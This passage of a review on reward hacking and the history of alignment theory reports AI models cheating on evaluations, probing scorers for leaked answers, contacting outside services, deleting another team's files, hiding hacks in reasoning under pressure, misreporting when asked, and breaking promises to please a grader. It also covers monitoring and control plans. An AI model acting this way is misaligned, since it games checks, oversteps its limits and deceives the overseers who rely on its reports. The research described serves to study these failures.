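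With the absent supervisor, the largest model reached about 40 visible points and 25 hidden ones. An agent that always crossed the penalised tile would average less than 35 visible points, so this model must have learned to avoid the tile in most supervised episodes and cross it in the others. The model with 7 billion parameters reached only about 25 visible points in its better runs, far below the 41 it could have scored safely. It had settled on the first strategy that gave it reward, which fits Turner's account of training better than the idea that an agent searches for as much reward as possible.

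A result from the island world resembles the theorem of Martin and colleagues that an agent with only negative rewards seeks death. The models lose a point at each step, and the smaller ones rarely found the goal that would have made up for these losses. They learned in training to walk into the water, because drowning ended the episode and the losses. They had also mistaken the water for the goal, so they did not knowingly choose death, but they had the same incentive as the agent in the theorem.

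### Cheating at realistic tasks

Outside the gridworlds, whether a model has cheated can depend on how the task is worded. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that the test would measure its "ability to play chess" and left a chess engine available. The model used the engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned this in its final answer. After Hoang defined the model's own ability as what it could work out by its own reasoning, the model used the engine in none of the next five games. The model was exploiting a loosely worded task, and in this small sample a clearer instruction was enough to stop it.

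In other tests, models broke clear rules. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026, in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, that it had found cheating in all its capability evaluations. In the study's cybersecurity tasks, a model had to find a hidden string of characters by an approved route. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, some of the models' actions were explicitly prohibited. A Chinese news report, 茄子 (2026), *最新安全评估报告*, gives the five models' rates of attempted cheating, which ranged from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

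The models searched the internet for published solutions, attacked systems outside the task and probed the evaluation software for leaked answers. When an agent solves a test using information the designers did not intend it to have, NIST, the US standards agency, calls this "solution contamination". In one case, a faulty set-up made the task impossible, and the model wrote and ran code that contacted services outside AISI's systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. The models' written reasoning did not always reveal the cheating, and neither did their answers when they were asked about it.

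Most of this behaviour consists of searching for the answer by forbidden means. A model that looks up a solution does not alter the scoring process. AISI also cautions that cheating does not imply a human-like intention to deceive.

In the experiment by Farquhar and colleagues discussed earlier, a model changed how its work was scored by learning to write trivially easy tests for its own program. The designers had assigned it to write the tests, so it did not have to break into anything.

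Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety, compares more recent models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The company measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks and averages the rate over 25 scenarios. In December 2026 the cheating test covered 20 models.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
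| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The last figure comes from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), which also describes the test. The figure combines tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary, so it cannot show how often models tamper with the scorer. For example, one agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using. This was careless or worse, but the agent did not touch its score. The spread between models still suggests that cheating depends heavily on how developers train them and is not an inevitable result of greater capability.

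A low rate is reassuring only if the test catches most of the cheating. Training can make cheating harder to see, as Google found while developing its Gemini models. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the company's approach to safety for that model.

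During this run, the model used 61% fewer words associated with hacking. But features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If both measures describe the same hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, the share of unmentioned hacks stayed about the same.

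Google's result concerns the exploitation of loosely specified tasks and how visible it is. It does not show that the model intended to hide anything, because pressure on its reasoning could have made it discuss shortcuts openly less often even without such intent. Uesato and colleagues saw a similar effect in 2020, when an agent trained against a tampering detector learned to tamper in steps too small to detect.

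### Models that follow the grader

None of these studies shows whether a model pursues reward as a goal. A model whose goal is to please its users behaves like one whose goal is a high score, as long as the grader rewards what users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. The study was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception.

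Højmark and colleagues took two copies of the same model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. The first set said that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The second set reversed these preferences. Both copies then attempted a programming task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. If the model followed the grader's preferences, the copy trained on the first set would break the promise more often. If it followed the leadership's, the copy trained on the second set would.

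They trained the beliefs into the models because a model may recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, treated such a conflict as a test and sided with the user. The table shows how often two versions of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise. Each figure is based on about 300 runs. Both versions came from a training run for capabilities only, with no safety training.

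| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents. Documents about a grader that rewards finishing the task barely changed that rate, while documents about an honest grader almost stopped the promise-breaking. Its honesty depended on what it believed would be rewarded. Across 14 programming evaluations, sensitivity to the grader's supposed preferences also tended to grow during training, while sensitivity to other people's preferences changed less.

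Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. After OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat on tests, its behaviour shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, up from 33. Practice at exploiting loosely specified tasks can apparently encourage a model to pursue reward, even though the two behaviours are different.

Some of the models' written reasoning also supports this. In one example, a user asked for an odd number, but hidden data showed that the grader would reward an even one, and the model chose to satisfy the grader. Højmark and colleagues picked this example because it was striking. In a more systematic analysis, they found that the two o3 versions reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39–42%.

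This is the closest evidence so far that training by reward can produce what Turner doubted it would. The study covers unreleased versions without safety training, so its rates do not apply to the products people use. It measures how far a model's behaviour follows its beliefs about the grader, but not why. A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, as AIXI values reward. Or it might have some other goal and seek approval so that nobody modifies it, as Omohundro's argument implies. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model of the second kind would have no reason to keep satisfying graders once they could no longer affect what it cares about.

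## Forums, MIRI workshops and academic papers

Researchers at MIRI and writers on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, had discussed many of the Canberra group's safety questions before the group turned them into theorems. They did so in essays and comment threads, often without mathematics. The acknowledgements in Leike's thesis show the close ties between the two communities. Leike thanks MIRI for making it possible to run research workshops, and thanks four fellow students, Daniel Filan, Emily Cutts Worthington, Mayank Daswani and Buck Shlegeris, for encouragement to read more of LessWrong and the blog Slate Star Codex. MIRI, Google DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, helped pay for Leike's travel.

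### The MIRIx workshops

The workshops were part of MIRIx, a programme that MIRI (2014) announced in *MIRI wants to fund your independently-organized Friendly AI workshop*. MIRI paid the expenses of mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers who organised their own meetings. A meeting could be an evening of reading papers with friends over snacks, or several days of work on one problem. MIRI sometimes sent a researcher to the first meeting or had one join by Skype.

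MIRI said the spending was meant to get more people thinking about AI safety and to find researchers to hire or invite to its main workshops. Everitt was the contact for the Canberra group, one of about fifteen groups on MIRI's list. MIRI had ended the programme by 2024.

At least one of the group's main safety papers began at a MIRIx workshop. Everitt and colleagues write that their work on self-modification "grew out of" one, and they thank two other participants, David Johnston and Samuel Rathmanner. They cite Nate Soares of MIRI on corrigibility and Dewey on value learning. Everitt and Hutter's wireheading paper of the same year borrows a principle from Armstrong, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute.

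### What changed when an argument became a theorem

Omohundro argued informally that almost any advanced system would protect its goals. Hibbard proved a version of this for one agent in 2012, and the Canberra group's self-modification paper then identified which agents the result holds for.

When Everitt and colleagues stated the argument formally, they found a difficulty that was not apparent in prose. A policy assigns an action to every history. If an agent can choose any policy as its successor, it must have at least as many actions as there are policies. But there are always more policies than actions, for the same reason that a set always has more subsets than members. They therefore let the agent choose among names for policies, such as the texts of computer programs, and accepted that some policies have no name. They had to prove separately that an optimal policy still exists and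 that one can assume it has a name.

The formal version also omitted Omohundro's cases of bargaining and revenge, and the possibility that someone else, such as the designers, might restore the agent's old utility function. A real system would have to learn what each modification does, and Everitt and colleagues call adding this to the model an important next step.

### The grain of truth problem

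The closest collaboration between Canberra and MIRI concerned a problem from game theory in which several Bayesian agents interact for a long time. Each agent has a prior over the others' possible policies and plays the best response to its beliefs. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that if such agents know the game and repeat it forever, they eventually play almost as in an ε-Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain more than a small amount ε by changing policy while the others keep theirs.

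The theorem requires each agent's prior to give positive probability, a "grain of truth", to what the others actually do. This condition is hard to meet because the others are Bayesian agents too, so the prior must cover policies that are best responses to beliefs about policies. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same class.

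*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. One class of policies contains only those that cooperate until some fixed step, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. An agent that expects its opponent to start defecting at step 10 may do best to start at step 9, and that policy is also in the class. Two such agents will either cooperate forever or both end up defecting forever. If one adds tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer always in the class.

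Small classes like this one were the only known solutions. AIXI does not solve the problem, because its prior excludes any world that contains a second AIXI. If two agents instead predict each other by simulation, the first must simulate the second simulating the first, and so on without end, so neither finishes. Hutter had listed the problem as an open question in 2009.

### An oracle that can answer questions about itself

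The missing tool came from MIRI. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, described the kind of oracle that MIRI's reflective AIXI relies on. Programs can consult it about one another, even when those programs consult the same oracle. A program submits a question of the form "Does program $T$, given input $x$, output 1 with a probability above $p$?" The oracle follows two rules:

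$$\Pr(T(x)=1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{yes} \qquad\qquad \Pr(T(x)=0) > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{no}$$

In all other cases, it may answer either way or at random. This applies if the probability is exactly $p$, and can also apply if the program sometimes runs forever without answering.

The oracle's freedom to answer at random prevents a paradox. A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability above 1/2, and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, and if it always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so the oracle is wrong either way. If the oracle answers yes 60% of the time, the program outputs 1 only 40% of the time, and the rules then require the oracle to always answer no. The only consistent oracle answers yes or no with equal probability. The program then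 outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, in which case the rules allow any answer.

Leike and colleagues built their class from every environment that a program with access to the oracle can compute. If a program may stop producing output, the oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible outputs. A program with access to the oracle can also compute the Bayesian mixture of all these environments, so the mixture belongs to the class it averages over.

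They then had to show that the agent's best action is within reach of such a program. Computing the values of two actions $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and comparing them isn't enough, because a program that calculates two numbers ever more precisely can never confirm that they are equal, and would run forever in a tie. Leike and colleagues instead construct a program $T$ that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(V(\alpha) - V(\beta) + 1\big)$$

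and ask the oracle whether this exceeds 1/2. If $\alpha$ is worth 0.7 and $\beta$ is worth 0.4, the probability is 0.65, the oracle says yes and the agent takes $\alpha$. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may choose at random, which does no harm because both actions are equally good.

A Bayesian agent that considers every environment in the class can therefore itself run on a machine with the oracle. This means the class also includes environments that contain other such agents, and each agent's prior gives those environments some weight.

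Fallenstein and her co-authors had proved that a reflective oracle exists, but their proof gave no way to find one. Leike and colleagues supplied a procedure that assigns provisional answers to the first $k$ questions, runs the programs concerned for $k$ steps and checks the answers for contradictions. It then refines the answers and adds another question, backtracking if it gets stuck. Each answer eventually stops changing, although nobody can tell when it has done so. An ordinary computer could in principle approximate the oracle this way, but with no guarantee at any moment of how close it is.

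### When the agents do not know the game

In Kalai and Lehrer's setting, the players know the rules and payoffs. Bayesian agents that must also learn them can fail even with a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues show this with matching pennies, a game in which two players each show one side of a coin. The first player wins if the sides match, and the second wins otherwise.

Each player has a dogmatic prior, which makes it expect zero reward forever if it departs from a certain policy. The first player's policy is to repeat heads, heads, tails, and the second's is always to show heads. The first wins two-thirds of the rounds and the second wins one-third. Either could win every round by changing its play, but neither tries because of its prior, so they never reach an equilibrium.

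Thompson sampling solves this problem, as it does for a single agent, because it keeps testing other explanations. The main theorem states that there are policies based on Thompson sampling for which, in any computable game and for any ε above zero, the probability that an agent's policy is within ε of the best response to the others approaches 1. The agents don't need to know the rules or even that other agents exist.

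Like most results in the limit, the guarantee gives no time by which the agents will play well. It also covers only situations that arise, so an agent may respond badly to a move that its opponents never make. An equilibrium may also be a poor outcome. For example, two players who defect forever in the prisoner's dilemma are in equilibrium, but both would be better off if they cooperated.

MIRI announced the result in June 2016 as the solution to a longstanding open problem in game theory. In a forum discussion, *Is the logical induction result going to be published/presented at a conference?*, a MIRI representative said that, of the papers MIRI had sent to the funder Open Philanthropy for review, this was the only one written with academic outreach in mind. Open Philanthropy left it out of the review, which focused on whether MIRI's research programme would help with alignment. The paper's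 abstract does not mention safety. A game theorist could judge the proof without holding any view about dangerous AI, which made the paper suitable for outreach but gave a funder less reason to count it as safety research.

It bears on safety indirectly. An assistant that learns what a person wants has to model someone who is also modelling the assistant, and the usual convergence theorems apply only if the assistant's prior includes such a person.

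### The 2025 continuation

Nine years later, Leike and Taylor returned to the problem with Hutter and Cole Wyeth in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter et al., 2025). They found that the earlier paper had not fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. It had asserted without proof that Bayesian agents would converge in a known, repeated game, and had not constructed the class of policies needed for the proof. It had also stated that every agent must know the others are Bayesian, which turned out to be unnecessary.

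Wyeth and colleagues construct a single policy ζ that an agent can use to model an unknown opponent. For every policy π that a program with the oracle can compute, there is a positive constant $c$ such that ζ gives any sequence of actions at least $c$ times the probability that π gives it. An agent that models each opponent with ζ therefore never rules out what the opponent really does. They use ζ to prove that purely Bayesian players of a known repeated game eventually play almost as in an ε-Nash equilibrium, without the extra exploration of Thompson sampling.

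This is surprising in a game like matching pennies, where the equilibrium requires both players to choose at random. A Bayesian agent never needs to randomise, because some fixed action is always at least as good as any other. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, someone who has noticed that an opponent usually plays rock would play paper. In the new theorem, the randomness comes from the oracle, which may choose at random when two actions are equal in value.

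Earlier authors had published several proofs that such convergence is impossible, and Wyeth and colleagues explain how their class escapes two of them.

- John Nachbar had shown that four reasonable properties of a class of policies cannot all hold. One of them requires every random policy to have a deterministic counterpart in the class that only takes actions the random one takes with at least some fixed probability. The new class lacks this property. It contains a policy that asks the oracle at step $t$ what the $t$-th program on a list would do, and then does the opposite, so every deterministic program on the list disagrees with it somewhere.
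- Dean Foster and Peyton Young had shown that if one adds a tiny random amount to each payoff, two actions almost never have exactly the same value, so rational players stop randomising. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their class allows only a countable range of games, which excludes arbitrary changes of this kind. The oracle also has enough influence on the agents' beliefs to make two values exactly equal.

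Both answers depend on the oracle, and all the players must share the same one. Many different oracles satisfy the rules, and players who consulted different ones might not make consistent predictions about each other. Wyeth and colleagues concede that the assumption of a shared oracle is hard to justify for people, but speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

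The assumption is more natural for an agent that predicts itself. In their results on Self-AIXI, Catt and colleagues assumed that the agent's policy belonged to the class of policies it considered, but they gave no example of such a class. The policies computable with a reflective oracle form one, although another technical condition of the convergence result remains unproved.

Wyeth announced the paper in a forum post, *New Paper on Reflective Oracles & Grain of Truth Problem*, noting that no journal had published it yet because peer review is slow. In the post, Wyeth recommended it to newcomers over the 2016 version and corrected a mistake in one of the proofs. The Long-Term Future Fund, part of the effective altruism movement, supported the work with a grant.

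### Conferences and a map of the field

The group published in places with very different readers.

| Conference | Field | Work by the group |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) | General AI, with a small community | Self-modification, value reinforcement learning, and death (2016); the off-switch game (2017) |
| Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) | Reasoning with probabilities | Thompson sampling and the grain of truth (2016) |
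| Conference on Learning Theory (COLT) | Mathematics of machine learning | Bad priors (2015); pessimism (2020) |
| International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) | All of AI | Corrupt reward and the AIXI simulations (2017); the literature review (2018) |
| AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence | All of AI | BoMAI (2020) |

The AGI conference suited papers that started from the premise of a superhuman agent. Omohundro had presented the argument about AI drives there in 2008. The early papers at UAI and COLT dealt with established questions about learning, so readers did not have to accept any premise about future machines. From 2017, the group also published work explicitly about safety at the large general conferences.

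The *AGI Safety Literature Review* helped connect these audiences. Everitt and colleagues intended it as an accessible, up-to-date collection of references for an emerging field. It covers safety problems and proposed solutions, along with ideas about the nature of general AI, forecasts of when it will arrive and accounts of what might follow. Newcomers could learn about the problems in one place without reading the forums, and academics could cite the review instead of scattered posts and technical reports. Everitt and colleagues thank Matthew Graves, Kaj Sotala, Ramana Kumar and Daniel Eth for comments.

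### A prize and its critics

In 2018 Everitt and Hutter won the first prize of \$5,000 in the second round of the AI Alignment Prize for their long report on the alignment problem. Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev ran the competition with money from Paul Christiano. They received 37 entries and named five winners, who shared \$15,000. They praised the report for its rigour and for bringing together a lot of earlier work. The other winners, most of whom won for forum posts, were Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy of MIRI, Armstrong, and Alex Zhu, who had no affiliation.

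One commenter on LessWrong asked why a prize meant to encourage new work should go to a 67-page paper that was already under way. Others replied that good work deserved reliable funding, and that judging entries by whether the prize had prompted them would lead entrants to pretend it had. Everitt wrote that the recognition mattered more than the money, and invited criticism.

Another reader's notes on particular sections included an objection to the report's measure of misalignment, which is the average gap between the agent's utility and the designer's. Suppose a designer rates two outcomes 0.4 and 0.6, while the agent rates them 0.2 and 0.8. Both prefer the second outcome, so the agent does exactly what the designer wants, but the measure gives a misalignment of 0.2. The example shows that a positive gap need not mean that the two disagree about what to do. It doesn't refute the theorem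 that uses the measure, because the theorem guarantees only a minimum for the designer.

The same reader doubted that decoupled feedback solves the problem it addresses. People can describe many situations to an agent, but it may later meet one that nobody thought to describe and have to generalise. The group's theorem on corrupt reward supports this doubt, because its guarantee that the agent learns the true reward covers only states about which the agent receives enough reports.

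Another objection applied to agents that base their reward on what would have happened under a harmless default policy. If the default is to do nothing, the agent may conclude that it is normal for puzzled programmers to be trying to repair it. The group's later diamond example avoids this problem because its default policy is to walk to the user, but designers would still have to find a suitable default for each real task.

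Everitt thanked the reader and promised to update the draft after a move between continents.

### A grant for the control problem

In July 2018 Hutter received \$276,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists ten grants, all from money donated by Elon Musk. The two largest, equal in size, went to Hutter and to Allan Dafoe's programme on AI governance. Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute, had written the corrupt reward paper with Everitt and Hutter the year before.

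The abstract on the Future of Life Institute's grant page, *The Control Problem for Universal AI* (2023), lists four gaps in Hutter's theory. Its agent does not model itself reliably, the theory covers only a single agent, the agent does not explore safely, and nobody understands well how to give it goals that match human values. LessWrong writers and MIRI had pressed the first point for years. The grain of truth result was already progress on the second.

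### Translation and original work

The group relied on others' ideas more for some topics than for others. In its work on self-modification, value reinforcement learning and quantilisation, it took ideas from Omohundro, Dewey, Armstrong and Taylor, and worked out exactly when those ideas apply or adapted them to new problems.

The results on exploration (dogmatic priors, the optimality of Thompson sampling and the curiosity theorem) answer questions that arose in Hutter's own theory and in the mathematics of learning, rather than on the forums. The no-free-lunch theorem for corrupt reward and the interpretation of missing probability as death added conclusions that informal discussion on the forums had not reached.

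The grain of truth result depended on work from both MIRI and Hutter's group. MIRI provided the oracle, and Leike added methods for measuring how far a problem is from being computable, as well as the theorem on Thompson sampling that the final step requires.

Forum arguments could also take years to reach academic papers. Bensinger's essay on the anvil objection appeared on LessWrong in 2014, but Wyeth and Hutter's theorems about joint AIXI, which test some of the critics' assumptions, date from 2025. Cohen and Hutter's defence of imitation, published the same year, replies to arguments by Yudkowsky and Christiano.

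## From Canberra to DeepMind's safety team

The Canberra group's ideas reached industry mainly because its members took jobs there. Several went to DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought. The connection is older than the group's safety research, because Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, had been Hutter's doctoral student.

### Legg and those who followed

Legg studied in Switzerland, where the University of Lugano accepted his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in June 2008. By then Hutter had left for Australia. The title page of Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which contains their mathematical definition of machine intelligence, lists Legg at IDSIA and Hutter at ANU. Their work together therefore overlapped with Hutter's first years in Canberra, but came well before the group turned to safety. Legg founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa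 Suleyman in 2010. According to Wikipedia's *Shane Legg*, he is the company's chief AGI scientist.

| Researcher | Earlier connection with Hutter | Link to DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | Doctoral student in Switzerland | Co-founder, 2010 |
| Orseau | Co-author on knowledge-seeking agents | On the staff by 2016 |
| Leike | Doctoral student in Canberra | On the staff by 2017 |
| Everitt | Doctoral student in Canberra | On the staff by June 2018 |
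| Hutter | – | Moved to London in 2019 |

Researchers' moves to DeepMind show up in the affiliations on their papers. The 2017 corrupt reward paper lists Everitt and Hutter at ANU, and Krakovna, Orseau and Legg at DeepMind. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a survey of universal agents by Aslanides, Leike and Hutter from the same year, lists Leike at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford, with the footnote "Now at DeepMind". The 2018 report on alignment by Everitt and Hutter lists Everitt at both DeepMind and ANU.

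Hutter is a senior researcher at DeepMind and an honorary professor at ANU. His job there does not by itself show that universal AI influenced the safety team, since his website describes his research as the foundations of learning and reasoning. He has kept up the connection with safety, however, and in 2024 gave a talk called "ASI Safety via AIXI" at the Australian AI Safety Forum. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

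### Leike's turn to experiments

Leike spent about six months at FHI after leaving Canberra, expecting to continue with theory. In a 2018 interview, Leike described turning towards experiments because few people had tried them on safety, there was plenty to do, and theoretical progress seemed harder (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*). DeepMind was then building up a very small technical safety team, and all three of the company's founders interviewed Leike for it.

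Leike and Legg then worked with researchers at OpenAI, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, on *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted to teach an agent a task that people can recognise but can't easily define, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. The method has three parts, which run at the same time:

1. A person watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one.
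2. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by assigning a reward to each moment of a clip.
3. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to maximise the predicted reward.

If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total rewards that the network assigns to the two clips, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

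For example, totals of 3 and 1 give a probability of 88%. If the person prefers the second clip, training lowers the first total relative to the second.

Value reinforcement learning, which Everitt and Hutter had proposed a year earlier, also treats feedback as evidence about what people want. But its agent needs a prior over utility functions and a test that rules out tampering. The reward model needs neither, but the method doesn't guarantee that the model is right. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that when people stopped giving feedback during training, the agent moved into situations the reward model had never seen. The model still assigned rewards with confidence, and the agent learned strange behaviour that nobody wanted.

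### What the reward-modelling agenda kept

The following year, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) turned this method into a research programme in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They define the agent alignment problem as creating agents that behave as their user intends, credit Dewey with its first formal treatment, and cite Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report among the works that refined it. Three of the six authors, Leike, Everitt and Legg, had written their doctoral theses under Hutter.

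The agenda also takes several specific ideas from Canberra.

| Idea | Original purpose | Use in the agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Reward tampering | To identify which parts of the reward process an agent has a reason to change | Separates attacks on the reward process from loopholes in the reward model, because the two may need different remedies |
| Decoupled feedback | To cross-check reports from faulty sensors | Warns the agent about bad outcomes before it causes them |
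| Judging plans by the current reward function | To remove the motive for changing the reward function | Lets an agent with a model of the world consult its reward model while planning |
| Bad priors | To show that AIXI may never explore enough | Gives one reason why an agent with a correct reward may still behave badly |

Decoupled feedback changed the most. Leike and colleagues want people to give feedback on situations the agent has never visited. A computer could generate videos of these situations, but the videos might leave out important details or make no sense, so descriptions in words may work better.

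They simplified the idea of an agent that judges plans by its current reward function, leaving out the group's finding that such an agent may resist correction. The omission matters for reward modelling because people are supposed to correct the reward model throughout training.

### What it replaced

Much of the Canberra theory describes what an ideal agent would do given a reward or a set of possible utility functions. Leike and colleagues instead start with people's feedback and a neural network. Their programme rests on the assumptions that a machine can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it.

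They hope that a good enough reward model will solve the specification problems all at once, including resistance to shutdown, side effects and cheating when no supervisor is present. To show that a suitable reward function exists, they take the set $H$ of all histories in which the agent behaves well. If $H$ isn't empty, a function that gives reward every few steps, but only while the history is in $H$, would make good behaviour optimal. They acknowledge that this doesn't show a network could represent such a function or learn it from a realistic amount of feedback.

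They propose recursive reward modelling for results that are too complicated for people to judge. People first train simpler agents, which then help them evaluate a more capable one. Suppose someone wants to train an agent to write fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every piece of feedback would take too long, but one assistant could summarise the plot while another checks the grammar. People can train these assistants with ordinary reward modelling, because a plot summary is easier to judge than a novel.

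The scheme could fail if errors build up from one stage to the next. If each stage kept 95% of the accuracy of the stage before, about 60% of the original accuracy would remain after ten stages. Leike and colleagues leave open whether this would happen, and suggest training some agents to look for other agents' mistakes.

The best theorems about AIXI hold for any computable environment, whereas the reward-modelling agenda aims for enough confidence to say that new systems are better aligned than existing ones. Its evidence comes from experiments on Atari games, where researchers could compare the learned reward with the real score. The two matched well in some games, such as Beamrider, and poorly in others, such as Breakout. When researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it, the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed. Leike and colleagues say such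 loopholes in the reward model may be the greatest weakness of their approach.

Hutter's former students drew different conclusions from the theory. Leike and colleagues thought agents trained only to imitate people were unlikely to compete in the long run, because a perfect imitator does no better than the people it copies. Cohen later recommended imitation for its safety.

Leike and colleagues treat the more abstract research on ideal agents, including the grain of truth result and Everitt's thesis, as a source of intuitions for practical work. They write that even if all the open problems in that research were completely solved, there would still be a gap between the theory and aligning real agents.

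### From reward tampering to a general theory of incentives

At DeepMind, Everitt continued the theoretical work by developing causal influence diagrams. The diagrams were already a collaborative effort when he arrived. In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter thank Pedro Ortega of DeepMind for "invaluable help" with the causal graphs, and Toby Ord of FHI for the idea of classifying types of wireheading.

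With Ryan Carey, Eric Langlois, Ortega and Legg, Everitt then extended the method beyond reward tampering in *Agent Incentives: A Causal Perspective* (2021). One of their examples is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Its choices can affect clicks by changing what users believe:

$$\text{posts shown} \to \text{users' opinions} \to \text{clicks}$$

The group's earlier work used the absence of such a path to rule out an incentive. Everitt and colleagues later proved that, for agents that make a single decision, whenever a diagram has such a path, some set of probabilities creates the incentive. In the example, designers could remove the path by rewarding the system for the clicks a model predicts from users' original opinions. The system would then gain nothing by changing anyone's mind. This is the same remedy as basing a robot's reward on something its actions can't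 influence.

The paper also covers fairness. An agent has a response incentive if its best decision changes when some fact changes. A diagram can show whether a system that predicts students' grades might have an incentive to respond to their race, even if nobody gives it that information directly.

To draw a diagram, someone must first decide which parts of a system are agents. In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton, Everitt and colleagues defined an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently, and proposed testing for this experimentally. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that performs well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The result gives some support for applying causal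 analysis to trained networks. But an agent can model what causes reward without having reward as its goal, so the theorem doesn't answer Turner's objection.

### Language models and a change of method

Hutter and Catt, both from the Canberra group, also helped write *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), which tested DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 language models for persuasion and deception, cybersecurity skills, the ability to spread to other computers, and the ability to reason about themselves. The reasoning tests checked whether a model would alter its own implementation when doing so helped with its task, an ability that Everitt and colleagues had assumed in their work on self-modification. The evaluators found no strong dangerous capabilities in these early models, but they reported warning signs.

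DeepMind's 2025 plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), is further from the theory. It has 30 authors. Everitt, Turner and Neel Nanda are core contributors, and Legg is a co-author. Nanda designed the pessimistic imitator with Cohen and Hutter.

Shah and colleagues considered it plausible that powerful AI would arrive by 2030 and doubted that methods with general theoretical guarantees would be ready in time, so they concentrated on measures that developers could quickly add to existing training methods. They also expected capabilities to grow without large, sudden jumps, so they planned for the next several increases in scale and left more powerful systems for later. The Canberra group, by contrast, had studied AIXI to find problems that remain however capable an agent becomes.

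The plan also drops Everitt and Hutter's numerical measure of misalignment. Shah and colleagues consider a system misaligned if it knowingly causes harm its developer did not intend. If an AI that runs a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs repair, they call this a mistake and leave it to ordinary safety engineering.

Their first defence against misalignment is better training, which includes using AI to help people supervise AI, as in recursive reward modelling. The second, in case training fails, is to treat the model as an untrusted insider, restricting its access and monitoring it constantly. They warn that training a model against its monitor could teach it to hide bad behaviour, as happened on a small scale in Uesato and colleagues' experiment with a tampering detector.

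### Careers elsewhere

Leike joined OpenAI in 2021, according to Wikipedia's *Jan Leike*. MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, credits Leike in its profile *Jan Leike* with prototyping reinforcement learning from human feedback at DeepMind and helping to develop ChatGPT at OpenAI.

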